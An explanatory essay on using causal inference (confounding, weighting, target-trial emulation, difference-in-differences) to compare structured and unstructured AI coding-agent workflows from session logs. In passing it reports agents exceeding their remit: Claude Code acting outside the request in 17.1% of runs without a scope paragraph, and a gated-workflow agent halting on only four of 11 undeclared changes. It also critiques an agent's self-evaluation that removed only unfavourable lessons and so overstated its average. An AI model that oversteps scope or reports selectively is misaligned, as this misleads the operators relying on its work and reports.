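# Comparing AI Agent Workflows from Observational Data: Confounding, Selection and Study Design

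## What is being compared, and what a causal claim would say

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the result before acting again. Software developers now give agents much of the work of writing and changing code. Some developers use an unstructured workflow, typing requests as the work goes along. Others use a structured workflow, which has fixed stages, written specifications or required checks. Coding agents keep logs, so there are many recorded sessions of both kinds, and people who want to know which workflow works better often compare them.

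Such a comparison is observational because the developers chose their workflows rather than being assigned them. The reasons for their choices may also have affected how the work turned out. For example, a team might reserve its careful procedure for its hardest problems and then find that careful work fails more often. Statisticians have a vocabulary for this problem that makes most disputes over what can be proved from the logs much easier to follow.

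### Agents, scaffolds and logs

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it runs it in a loop and supplies tools and standing instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the agent scaffold, while many other writers call it the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a finer usage, in which the scaffold is what developers assemble before the model runs and the harness is the software that then runs it, but drops the distinction because the harness keeps reassembling the prompt and tools during the run. Either term works for comparing workflows. A workflow includes both this software and what the operator (the person directing the agent) does: writing, reading, approving, or leaving the agent to run overnight.

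Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, log every session by default. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 such sessions from the daily work of 43 developers, across 23 models. They define a session as an interaction that keeps its accumulated context (the conversation, the files the agent has read, the output of its tools) until it ends. Within a session, the operator makes requests, and the agent works through each request in steps. Each step is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. The log holds the operator's messages, the agent's actions and their results, the model's name and the time of every event. It has no field for how hard the task was, how well the operator knew the code, or whether the result still worked a month later, so an analyst has to infer these from the text or find them elsewhere.

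### One task under two workflows

Suppose a developer wants an invoicing program to export its records as a spreadsheet.

In an unstructured session, the developer types one sentence asking for an export button. The agent searches the code, edits four files, runs the program and reports that the button works. The developer tries it, sees that the day and month are swapped, and asks for a fix. Two requests later, the developer learns that the file includes cancelled invoices and asks the agent to leave them out. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name "vibe coding" for this style and points out that it creates a problem for teams, because what the developer wanted exists only in the chat, where colleagues cannot review it and later agents cannot read it.

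The same developer could use Spec Kit, a free toolkit that GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced. The developer describes what the export is for and why, and the agent expands this into a full specification. The developer reads the draft and notices the cancelled invoices before any code exists. The developer then gives some technical direction, and the agent writes a plan, breaks the specification and plan into tasks, and works through them. GitHub presents these documents as a replacement for "ad-hoc prompts".

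Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, describe a stricter version that they ran on nine features in seven projects of their own. The operator must approve each document in words before the next stage starts. A second agent, which has read-only tools, checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. Another agent carries out the tasks one at a time and may change only the files that the current task lists. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares an inventory of the files with the one it took at the start of the round, and it is instructed to stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

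### A workflow is a bundle

The structured session differs from the unstructured one in several ways at once. It has a written specification, approvals, a reviewer, limits on files, and a developer who has spent twenty minutes thinking about invoices. Often it also uses a different model. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code's `opusplan` setting plans with Opus and then switches to Sonnet to carry out the plan. If the export works better, any of these differences might be the reason.

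The unit of comparison can differ between workflows. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at the communications company Infobip research and plan once per project, then run every task in a fresh session. One feature might take ten sessions there and a single long session elsewhere, so a success rate per session would compare parts of one feature with the whole of another. The paper acknowledges that practitioners have no established way to measure whether its phases work better than unstructured delegation.

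"Does the workflow work?" can therefore mean several different things, and researchers have to choose which one to study. The exact quantity they try to estimate is called the estimand.

A study can estimate the effect of offering a workflow or the effect of using it. These differ because operators skip steps. One developer whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed drops the whole procedure when a live system needs an urgent fix. Suppose a company requires the workflow on 100 tasks and operators follow it on 70, where it raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. If the requirement changes nothing on the other 30, its average effect over all 100 tasks is 7 points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) gives the corresponding rule for randomised trials, which is to analyse participants by the treatment originally assigned to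 them, whether or not they complied. A manager deciding whether to require the workflow needs the 7-point estimate, while a developer who will certainly follow the steps needs one closer to 10. Operators and agents may also follow a workflow only in part. In Abdo and Brom's projects, the main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in four of those 11 cases, though the rule called for a stop every time.

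A study must also choose whether to compare whole systems or isolate one part. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three harnesses as complete systems, deliberately leaving their tools, context loading and retry logic as they are. That helps someone decide which harness to install, but it doesn't show which part caused a difference in results. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) suggests isolating a part instead, for example by giving agents the same model and tools but different loops. A pilot by Qu and colleagues, cited by Abdo and Brom, isolated a paragraph at the end of a prompt that stated what was in and out of scope. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code never acted outside the request when the prompt included that paragraph, but did so in 17.1% of runs when only that paragraph was removed.

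Agarwal and colleagues propose a cleverer split into three groups. In the first, the developer writes a specification and the agent receives it. In the second, the developer writes one but it is withheld from the agent. In the third, the developer writes none. If the withheld specification helps as much as the delivered one, the benefit came from making the developer think. Any such estimate of one part's effect depends on the rest of the bundle. For example, a reviewer agent may help a good deal when the specification is vague and hardly at all when it is precise.

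The remaining choice is which tasks the claim covers. A procedure that is worth the extra work on a month-long migration may not be worth it for fixing a typo.

### Two outcomes for every session

The standard way to state a causal claim is to give each session two potential outcomes. Y(1) is how the session would turn out under the structured workflow, and Y(0) is how it would turn out without it. The effect for that session is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody sees both outcomes, because the developer built the export one way or the other, so researchers estimate the average effect over many sessions instead. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) links this framework to 1970s papers by the statistician Donald Rubin. It also states that the framework requires each potential outcome to be well defined and one unit's outcomes not to depend on the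 treatment other units get.

Both conditions are hard to meet with agent workflows. *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) states one as "only one version of the treatment", but tools called "spec-driven" come in many versions. Agarwal and colleagues compared the documentation of five. OpenSpec requires no approval, Amazon's Kiro requires it between phases, and Conductor requires it for the specification, the plan and every phase. Y(1) means little until a study specifies which version it refers to. The independence condition may also fail, because a specification file that stays in the project may guide the next agent that works there, even in a session that counts as unstructured.

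### What else affects the outcome

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from the workflow to the outcome represents the effect in question.

The task sits above the workflow and the outcome in the diagram, with an arrow to each. Hard tasks fail more often, and they also lead people to use more structured workflows. For example, Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to ask for a plan before any change that touches more than two or three files. Something that affects both the choice of workflow and the outcome is a confounder, and an analyst who ignores it will attribute its effect to the workflow. The operator is another confounder, with arrows to both, because skilled people may favour one workflow and would do well with either.

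*Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) recounts how earlier studies credited continuous integration (automatically building and testing each change to the code) with improvements in quality, until a causal analysis identified the age of the project as a confounder. The paper describes the confounder as "mediating" the relationship, which is a little misleading, because a mediator lies on the path from the workflow to the outcome. For example, a workflow might make the developer think harder, and the thinking might improve the code. To find the total effect of a workflow, an analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, because holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

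Researchers sometimes exclude part of an effect on purpose. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), which studies how much engineers used a coding assistant and doesn't compare workflows, holds measured coding time constant. It therefore estimates the effect of Copilot use on output for a given amount of coding time, which excludes any gains from saving time. This is a legitimate estimand as long as it isn't interpreted as the total effect.

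The model is a mediator when the workflow selects it, as `opusplan` does, but a confounder when a team happens to adopt specifications in the month that a better model comes out.

Recording goes below workflow and outcome in the diagram, with an arrow from each, because both affect whether a session reaches the dataset. A structured session leaves documents in the project, which make it easier to find later, and a successful session is more likely to end in code that somebody keeps. Recording is therefore a collider, a common effect of two variables, and looking only at recorded sessions can create a difference between workflows even where the workflow has no effect. If failed structured sessions can be found through their documents while failed unstructured ones are lost, structure will look worse than it is. Adjusting for task and operator does not fix this, because the dataset still lacks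 the failed unstructured sessions.

### The naive difference and its two parts

The naive difference is the success rate of the structured sessions minus that of the unstructured ones. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, shows how it splits. Write Z = 1 for structured sessions, Z = 0 for unstructured ones, and E for an average. The naive difference is

E[Y(1) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0].

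Subtract and add E[Y(0) | Z = 1], the success rate that the structured sessions would have had without structure, and the expression becomes

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + { E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] }.

The first term is the effect of the workflow on the sessions that used it. The term in braces is the selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups even if no session had used the workflow. This split follows from algebra, so it holds for any dataset. But E[Y(0) | Z = 1] can't be observed, because it is the average outcome that the sessions using the workflow would have had without it.

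An invented example with 200 sessions shows how much this can matter.

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) |
| Easy tasks | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 68 of 80 succeed (85%) |
| All tasks | 66 of 100 succeed (66%) | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) |

Structured sessions look 12 points worse overall, even though they do better on both hard and easy tasks. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the structured sessions are mostly hard tasks and the unstructured sessions are mostly easy ones.

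Suppose difficulty is the only relevant difference between the groups. Without structure, the 80 hard tasks in the structured group would have succeeded at 50% and the 20 easy ones at 85%, for a total of 40 + 17 = 57 successes. The group actually had 66, so the effect on the structured sessions is +9 points. The selection bias is 57 − 78 = −21 points, and adding it to the effect gives the observed difference of −12 points.

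The answer also depends on which sessions the question covers. For the unstructured group, which had easier tasks, the same figures imply that structure would have added 6 points. Across all 200 sessions, the average effect is 7.5 points. In Ding's terms, a causal average applies the same mix of hard and easy tasks to both groups, while the naive difference uses each group's own mix.

These results depend on the assumption about difficulty, which cannot be checked from the table. Suppose instead that the more skilled operators preferred structure and would have succeeded on 65% of those 80 hard tasks without it. The structured group would then have had 52 + 17 = 69 successes without structure. The effect would be −3 points and the selection bias −9 points, but the table would be the same.

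The task also influences success in real data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 fixed programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Those scaffolds differed in their tools and had no human approval steps, so the scaffold figure is weak evidence about structured workflows. A small share of variance can still reflect a substantial effect. A gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size, centred on a success rate of 50%, explains only 1% of the variance. But a modest difference in the mix of tasks can easily hide an effect of that size.

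### Four views on the evidence

Ding reports that the statistician Harold Dorn wanted anyone planning an observational study to ask how they would do it if they could run a controlled experiment. Most answers from people who study agents fall into four groups.

Some researchers think logged sessions are good enough if the analyst measures how the tasks and operators differ and adjusts for those differences. Others distrust comparisons between different people and projects, and would rather follow the same projects before and after they change how they work. A third approach is to assign workflows to real tasks at random. The tasks given each workflow would then, on average, have gone equally well without a structured workflow, so the expected selection bias would be zero. Other researchers prefer to run a fixed set of tasks under each workflow so that the mix of tasks cannot differ, and accept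 that these tasks may not resemble the work that people bring to agents.

Many researchers combine these methods. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, for instance, compares each engineer with the same engineer in other weeks and also adjusts for effort, because a randomised trial was not feasible.

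## The case for comparing logged sessions after adjustment

A team that has used coding agents for a few months already has a dataset in its session logs. The logs cost almost nothing to collect, record real operators doing work they needed done, and cover more sessions than most experiments could. Suppose an agent deletes something important in one session in a thousand. A trial of 200 sessions would have an 82% chance of including no such case, while a company's log of 50,000 sessions would contain about 50 cases, provided the log includes failed sessions.

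The best argument for using logs is that they contain the developers' requests. A developer chooses a workflow for a particular task, and the log holds the developer's own description of that task, often along with earlier sessions on the same code. An analyst who can see most of what the developer saw can compare sessions that looked alike when the developer made the choice. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, consider such comparisons most convincing when researchers understand and have measured what leads people to choose one option over another.

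Many decisions about workflows are also easy to reverse. A team deciding whether to keep its specification template for another month can act on weaker evidence than a regulator needs to approve a drug.

### Adjusting for what the log records

Adjustment means comparing sessions that were alike before the workflow began. Let X be everything the analyst has measured about a session up to that point, such as task difficulty and the operator's experience. The propensity score, e(X), is the probability that a session with those characteristics uses the structured workflow.

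Adjustment requires unconfoundedness and overlap. Unconfoundedness means that among sessions with the same covariates X, the choice of workflow is unrelated to how the session would turn out under either one. Overlap means that the propensity score e(X) is above 0 and below 1, so sessions with any given X sometimes use each workflow.

These conditions are hard to meet at the same time. If a team always writes a specification for changes to more than three files, the analyst knows exactly why each session got its workflow, but has no large changes made without a specification for comparison. If developers sometimes break the rule, there is overlap, but the analyst has to assume that whatever made them break it did not also affect the outcome.

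The simplest method is stratification, which compares workflows within groups of similar sessions and then averages the results. In the invented example of 200 sessions, it gives the same average effect as before, 7.5 points. But the groups soon become too small as characteristics are added. Five characteristics with three levels each make 243 groups, more than the number of sessions in the example, and one analysis of review use had only 88 threads.

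Matching pairs each structured session with a similar unstructured one. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) uses matching to compare types of code change rather than workflows. It pairs agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) that change both application code and deployment infrastructure with ones that change only application code. The two requests in a pair must match exactly on four characteristics, including which agent wrote them and whether they contain test files, and must change a similar number of application files.

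Strict matching can discard a lot of data. The example has 80 hard structured sessions but only 20 hard unstructured ones, so if each session can join only one pair, 60 hard structured sessions have no partner. The resulting 40 pairs are half hard and half easy, and their average effect is about 7.5 points. An analyst who reuses the 20 hard unstructured sessions can match all 100 structured sessions and recover the 9-point effect on that group.

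Inverse propensity weighting keeps every session but gives more weight to those whose workflow was unusual for their type of task. In the example, the propensity e(X) is 0.8 for hard tasks and 0.2 for easy ones. A structured session gets a weight of 1/e(X), and an unstructured one gets 1/(1 − e(X)).

| | Weight | Sessions after weighting | Successes after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, hard | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 80 → 100 | 48 → 60 |
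| Structured, easy | 1/0.2 = 5 | 20 → 100 | 18 → 90 |
| Unstructured, hard | 1/0.2 = 5 | 20 → 100 | 10 → 50 |
| Unstructured, easy | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 80 → 100 | 68 → 85 |

Both workflows now have the same mix of tasks. Of the 200 structured sessions, 150 succeed (75%), compared with 135 of the 200 unstructured ones (67.5%). In the raw figures, the structured sessions were 12 percentage points behind.

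When overlap is poor, some weights become very large. A structured session with a propensity of 0.01 would count as 100 sessions, so one lucky result could decide the comparison. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) illustrates how much groups can differ, although it studies the adoption of agents rather than the choice of workflow. Its models for predicting which code repositories would adopt agents had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random adopter above a random non-adopter, so a value near 1 means few non-adopters look like adopters. With thousands of candidates there may still be enough good matches, and the study matches each adopter with up to three.

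Sometimes there is no overlap at all. *Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* describes a comparison in which all 14 sessions with a very large amount of context were productive, against 3 of the 8 sessions with the standard amount. But the first group always used Anthropic's Opus model and the second always used Sonnet, so no weighting can separate the effect of the context from that of the model.

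Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. To estimate what the success rate would be if every session were structured, the analyst predicts each session's outcome under structure and averages the predictions. The analyst then corrects this average by adding the weighted sum of the model's errors on the structured sessions, divided by the total number of sessions. As Imbens and Xu explain, the estimate approaches the true rate as the sample grows if either the propensities or the predictions are correct.

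In the example, suppose the model ignores difficulty and predicts a 66% chance of success for every session. That gives 52.8 predicted successes among the hard structured sessions, which had 48, and 13.2 among the easy ones, which had 18. The errors, actual minus predicted, are −4.8 and +4.8, and weighting changes them to −6 and +24. Their sum of 18, divided by 200 sessions, is 9 points, which raises 66% to the correct 75%. Now suppose the predictions are right, at 60% for hard tasks and 90% for easy ones, but the propensities are wrong. The errors within each group then add up to zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.

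A doubly robust estimate can still be wrong if both of its models leave out the operator's skill. Choosing the confounders is harder than the calculation, most of which software can now do. For example, the agent in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) fits doubly robust estimators from a template once it has a treatment, an outcome and a set of confounders.

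### Writing down the trial that the logs should imitate

Many log studies go wrong before any adjustment, because they count the wrong sessions or start counting at the wrong time. The epidemiologists Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, recommend first writing the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then following it as closely as the data allow. For a study of written specifications, the main parts of the protocol might look like this.

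| | The trial | The log study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | New features, in projects with automated tests, that nobody has started | The same, judged only from information available at the first request |
| Workflows | Approve a specification before the agent writes code, or start prompting at once | The workflow that the developer's first request begins |
| Assignment | At random | Adjustment for task, operator, project and model |
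| Start | The moment of assignment | The first request about the feature |
| Follow-up | 30 days | 30 days, including for abandoned features |
| Outcome | The feature is in use and nobody has reverted it | The same, from the project's history |

The protocol tracks features rather than sessions because different workflows split a feature into different numbers of sessions. It should also state the estimand, which here is the effect of starting a workflow.

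The choice of start time matters most. Suppose developers begin 100 features with a specification, abandon 15 before approving it, and succeed with 66, for a success rate of 66%. An analyst who identifies structured work by its approved specifications would see only 85 features and calculate 78%, because a feature has to survive until approval to count as structured. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016, *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*).

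It is also easy to make the opposite error of counting a feature as structured when its specification came late. A developer may start by prompting, get stuck, and write a specification on the third day. Under the protocol, that feature belongs to the unstructured group. Counting it as structured would blame the specification for trouble that came before it. The rule in *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) prevents both errors by requiring eligibility, assignment and start time to all refer to the same decision.

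The outcome needs similar care. Hernán and Robins warn that doctors who know a patient takes hormones may look harder for breast cancer and so find more of it. A reviewer agent creates the same problem if the outcome is the number of recorded defects, because a workflow with a reviewer will record more defects even if its code is no worse.

Medicine provides good evidence that careful design helps observational comparisons. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 emulations, which are observational studies designed to imitate randomised trials, with the trials they imitated. The correlation between their results was 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design more closely. But 99 of the 106 pairs concerned drugs. The review excluded behavioural and educational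 interventions because they depend on context and are hard to standardise, and agent workflows resemble those interventions more than they resemble drugs. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects to the word "emulation" on the grounds that observational data cannot reproduce random assignment.

### Testing for confounders that nobody measured

Some tests can show that an analyst has missed a confounder, though none can prove that the analyst has measured them all. One such test is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect is zero, so any difference must come from bias or chance. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) requires that the control have no causal link to the treatment or outcome it is paired with, and that it be open to the same biases as the comparison of interest.

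Agent logs offer several possible controls. An analyst could check how each operator's tasks went in the month before the team had a structured workflow. If the people who later chose structure already had a success rate 8 percentage points higher on similar tasks, the adjustment has missed something about them. Another control would be specifications that developers wrote only after finishing the code. These cannot have helped the agent, so if they also predict success, the reason is probably that the developers were careful or the projects were important.

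Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Negative controls* points out that two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. A failed test can also mislead, since the control may have a measurement problem that the main comparison does not.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a single number for this, the E-value. Let RR be the risk ratio, the success rate under one workflow divided by the rate under the other. For a ratio above 1,

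E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the example, RR is 75/67.5, or 1.11, and the E-value is about 1.46. A confounder could explain the whole effect if it was associated with both the workflow and success by risk ratios of 1.46, beyond what difficulty already accounts for, but not if both associations were weaker. For comparison, VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of 7.2 for a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breast-fed ones.

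A confounder of strength 1.46 is easy to imagine. Suppose that, among tasks of equal difficulty, skilled operators run 60% of the structured sessions and 41% of the unstructured ones, and succeed 80% of the time while other operators succeed 55% of the time. The ratio between each pair of percentages is close to 1.46. Skill alone would then make the structured sessions look 1.07 times as successful as the unstructured ones, which would account for about two-thirds of the apparent benefit. Skill would explain the whole benefit only in the worst case, where skilled operators ran every structured session and 68% of the unstructured ones.

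The E-value depends, inconveniently, on whether we count successes or failures. Counting failures in the same data gives a ratio of 32.5/25, or 1.3, and an E-value of 1.92. The E-value also doesn't account for chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.5-point effect runs from about −7 to +22 points, so those 200 sessions are not enough to justify choosing a workflow. When an interval is consistent with no effect, VanderWeele and Ding set its E-value to 1, the lowest possible.

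Agreement between several analyses can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) studied whether fighting other players early on makes people return to a video game the next day. The raw difference in return rates was 24 percentage points, and adjustment reduced it to between 14 and 17. Three algorithms for inferring the causal diagram produced the same estimate, but only because all three led to adjusting for the same single variable, whether the player had connected a digital wallet.

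### An agent that analysed its own lessons

Bob is an AI agent that blogs about its own work. It has more than 130 written lessons, and its software adds a lesson to its instructions when keywords in the session match. *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* describes how Bob evaluated them. For each lesson, Bob calculated the naive difference in average score between sessions with the lesson and sessions without it.

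In March 2026, this method marked 16 lessons as harmful across 577 sessions. Most of these lessons appeared in sessions where Bob was responding to failed builds or review comments. Such sessions score lower than those where it builds something new, so session type was a confounder.

By April the number of apparently harmful lessons had reached 23. Bob (2026), in *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2*, describes a function that checks each one against a list of known problems. Bob had already deleted ten of the lessons. Four advised on which workflow to use in complicated situations, so they appeared mainly in hard sessions. Three appeared in more than 80% of sessions, which left too few sessions without them for a comparison. Four more appeared mostly in monitoring or debugging sessions. Bob called the remaining two genuinely harmful.

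The labels don't prove that those two lessons are harmful. A lesson that matches no rule may still have a confounder that nobody wrote a rule for, and Bob suspects this of one of the two, the lesson on checking work in a web browser. Chance could also produce two such results, since about three of 130 lessons with no effect would look significantly harmful at the usual 5% threshold.

The labels also don't show that the other 21 lessons are harmless, because a lesson can appear in hard sessions and also make them worse. Bob found such a case in March. In *When Persistence Becomes a Vice* (2026), it describes a lesson on failed builds that it first dismissed as confounded. When Bob read the text, it found advice to keep trying through ten or more attempts. It concluded, mainly from this advice, that the lesson was wasting hours of work.

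The classifications were also unstable. The browser lesson was among the most helpful in March, at +0.249 on Bob's scoring scale, but on 8 April it was one of the two harmful ones, at −0.08. A day later, *Fixing the Lesson Saved the Lesson, But Broke the Dashboard* (2026) listed it as confounded, along with the lesson that had ranked first in March.

In that post, Bob also removed 32 confounded lessons, all with negative scores, from its overall average, which rose from +0.002 to +0.060. Bob's rules only catch confounding that makes a lesson look worse, so a lesson that looks helpful because it appears in easy sessions stays in the average. The new average is therefore probably too high.

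Comparing sessions of the same type would be better, as Bob's first post recommends. Bob also ran an experiment that gave a model the same nine tasks with all of its lessons and with none. *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026) reports that the model solved three more tasks with the lessons in the first trial, and the same number with or without them in the next two. Three trials are too few to show whether the lessons help.

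### LaLonde's test and the replies to it

The main objection to adjustment is that it has failed when researchers could check the answer. In the 1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to receive training or not. The experiment showed that training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with men from national surveys and tried to recover that figure with the statistical methods of the time.

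Imbens and Xu reproduce the results. With one large survey as the comparison group and no adjustment, training appeared to reduce earnings by $8,870. Adjusting for everything available gave estimates ranging from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466, depending on the comparison group. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing between them.

Part of the problem was poor overlap between the groups, since the men in the surveys had earned $14,000 to $19,000 in 1975 and those in the experiment about $3,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores to discard survey members who did not resemble the trainees. They also limited the data to men whose 1974 earnings were known. Their estimates came close to the experimental benchmark for these men, which was $1,794, and they concluded that adjustment worked if researchers compared similar people.

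Imbens and Xu tested that conclusion with ten modern methods. Once they had ensured overlap, the methods mostly agreed. With one survey, the estimates also matched the experimental result. With the other, every estimate was negative, whereas the experiment showed a small gain, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the modern methods did not reproduce the experimental result, as Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd had also found.

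The most damaging result came from a negative control, in which Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it had begun. Every method produced an estimate of a large loss with both surveys, including the one that had seemed to work. That survey's success may therefore have been luck, and an analyst without the experiment could not have known the right answer.

Logs contain far more information than the few facts LaLonde had about each person, but even detailed data may not be enough to make adjustment reliable. *Close Enough?* (2022) used data from 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. Neither propensity score matching nor a newer machine learning method could reliably recover the experimental results. A developer's choice of workflow may be easier to explain than Facebook's complicated, changing process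 for deciding who sees an advertisement. Still, a developer may choose a workflow because of a deadline or a bad experience with the same code last year, and never mention either to the agent.

Adjustment works better when researchers have a long record of earlier outcomes. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of lottery players that measured how prize size affected later earnings. The survey included six years of earnings before the win, and the negative controls strongly supported the adjusted estimates. Agent logs can contain a similar record if the same operators and projects appear for months before the workflow changes.

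## The case for tracking the same projects before and after a change

A project usually has the same programming language, the same tests and mostly the same developers in June as in May. An analyst who compares the project with its own past doesn't need to measure these traits, or even know which of them matter. The comparison also controls for unrecorded traits, such as how carefully a team reads code, provided they stay the same.

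A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the new workflow with the effects of anything else that changed over the same period, such as the release of a better model. Projects that keep their old workflow get the better model too, so an analyst can subtract their change in outcomes from the change in projects that switched. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

### Subtracting the shared trend

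Imagine a team that starts requiring approved specifications in June. The share of its code changes that it later reverts falls from 12% to 8%. Over the same period, a team that keeps its old workflow goes from 20% to 17%. The estimate is the first team's change minus the second team's change:

(8 − 12) − (17 − 20) = −4 + 3 = −1 percentage point.

The first team improved by four points, but the team that changed nothing also improved by three. Someone comparing the two teams only in June would have credited the specifications with a 9-point advantage, most of which the first team had before the change.

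In the notation of potential outcomes, write ΔY(0) for how much a project would have changed without the workflow. The difference-in-differences estimate then equals

the effect on the adopters + { E[ΔY(0) | adopters] − E[ΔY(0) | non-adopters] }.

The term in braces is again selection bias, now in changes rather than levels. The parallel-trends assumption is that this term is zero, meaning that without the workflow both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started from very different levels. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it involves an outcome that nobody observes.

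"The same amount" also depends on the scale. The second team's 3-point drop was a 15% reduction. If the first team would also have had a 15% reduction without specifications, it would have reached 10.2%, and the effect of specifications would be −2.2 points instead of −1. Researchers who take the logarithm of an outcome assume equal percentage changes.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) adds the assumption that a change has no effect before it starts. A team that hears in May about the new approvals might rush its riskiest work through before they start. That would make May's results worse, so the approvals would look more effective than they are.

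With several months of data, researchers can run an event study, which estimates a separate difference for each month before and after adoption. If the trends were parallel, the estimates for the months before adoption should be close to zero. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, did this with 13 months of data on 74 Java repositories that adopted agents and 77 matched controls. Their estimates before adoption were near zero, and a joint test found no sign of divergence (p = 0.90). However, such a test can miss a modest divergence and can't detect anything that begins in the same month as the adoption.

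Even with parallel trends, the choice of outcome can mislead. Larsen and Moghaddam counted architectural smells, which are structural problems such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. After adoption, the number of smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew by 12.8%. The total number of smells hardly changed, so the architecture hadn't improved.

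### When projects adopt in different months

Projects rarely all adopt in the same month. Researchers have traditionally handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + τD(i,t) + error.

Here Y(i,t) is the outcome for project i in month t, a(i) is the project's usual level, and b(t) is a shift that all projects share in that month. D(i,t) is 1 once the project has adopted the change and 0 before. The regression estimates the effect as a single number, τ.

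That number can be badly wrong if the effect grows over time. In an invented example, a workflow adds 2 finished features in a team's first month and 8 in its second, once the team is used to it, and nothing else changes.

| Features finished | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A (adopts in month 2) | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Project B (adopts in month 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Project C (never adopts) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

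We start with A and B alone. Between months 1 and 2, A gains 2 features while B, which hasn't adopted the workflow yet, gains none, so the difference is +2. Between months 2 and 3, B adopts it and gains 2, while A gains another 6 because its team is getting better at the workflow. The regression uses A as a control for B here, which gives 2 − 6 = −4. It then averages +2 and −4 to get an estimated effect of −1, although the workflow helped in every month that anyone used it and its true average effect is +4.

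Borusyak and colleagues derive the general formula behind this example and call comparisons with projects that have already adopted "forbidden comparisons". Including C, which never adopts, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the regression's estimate rises only to +2.

Their imputation estimator never uses a project as a control after it has adopted the workflow. It first estimates each project's level and each month's shift from the months without the workflow, which are month 1 for A, months 1 and 2 for B, and all three for C. It then predicts that each adopter would have finished 10 features a month without the workflow. Subtracting these predictions from the actual figures gives effects of 2 and 8 for A and 2 for B, which average to the correct 4. The method needs C because C is the only project without the workflow in month 3, so that month's shift could not be estimated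 without it.

The choice of estimator can matter a lot with real data. When Borusyak and colleagues re-estimated how much of their tax rebates American households spend, their figure was about half the usual one. But imputation still relies on parallel trends, so it can't correct for adopters who were already on a different trend before the change.

### From four projects to 718 firms

Most studies that follow projects over time are about adopting agents at all, rather than choosing a workflow for them. They vary greatly in quality.

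*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a search of 180 million repositories for traces of agents. It also gives monthly counts of commits (saved changes to the code) for four projects that adopted the OpenHands agent. These projects made 151 commits in the six months before adoption and 752 in the five months after, a 4.98-fold rise. Khosravani and Mockus warn that such figures "should not be read as effect sizes", and the monthly counts support the warning. Two of the four projects had no commits until the month before adoption, so they were probably just getting started. The combined count then fell from 387 in the first month after adoption to 7 in the fifth, compared with an average of 25 a month before adoption, though gaps in the most recent data may explain some of that fall.

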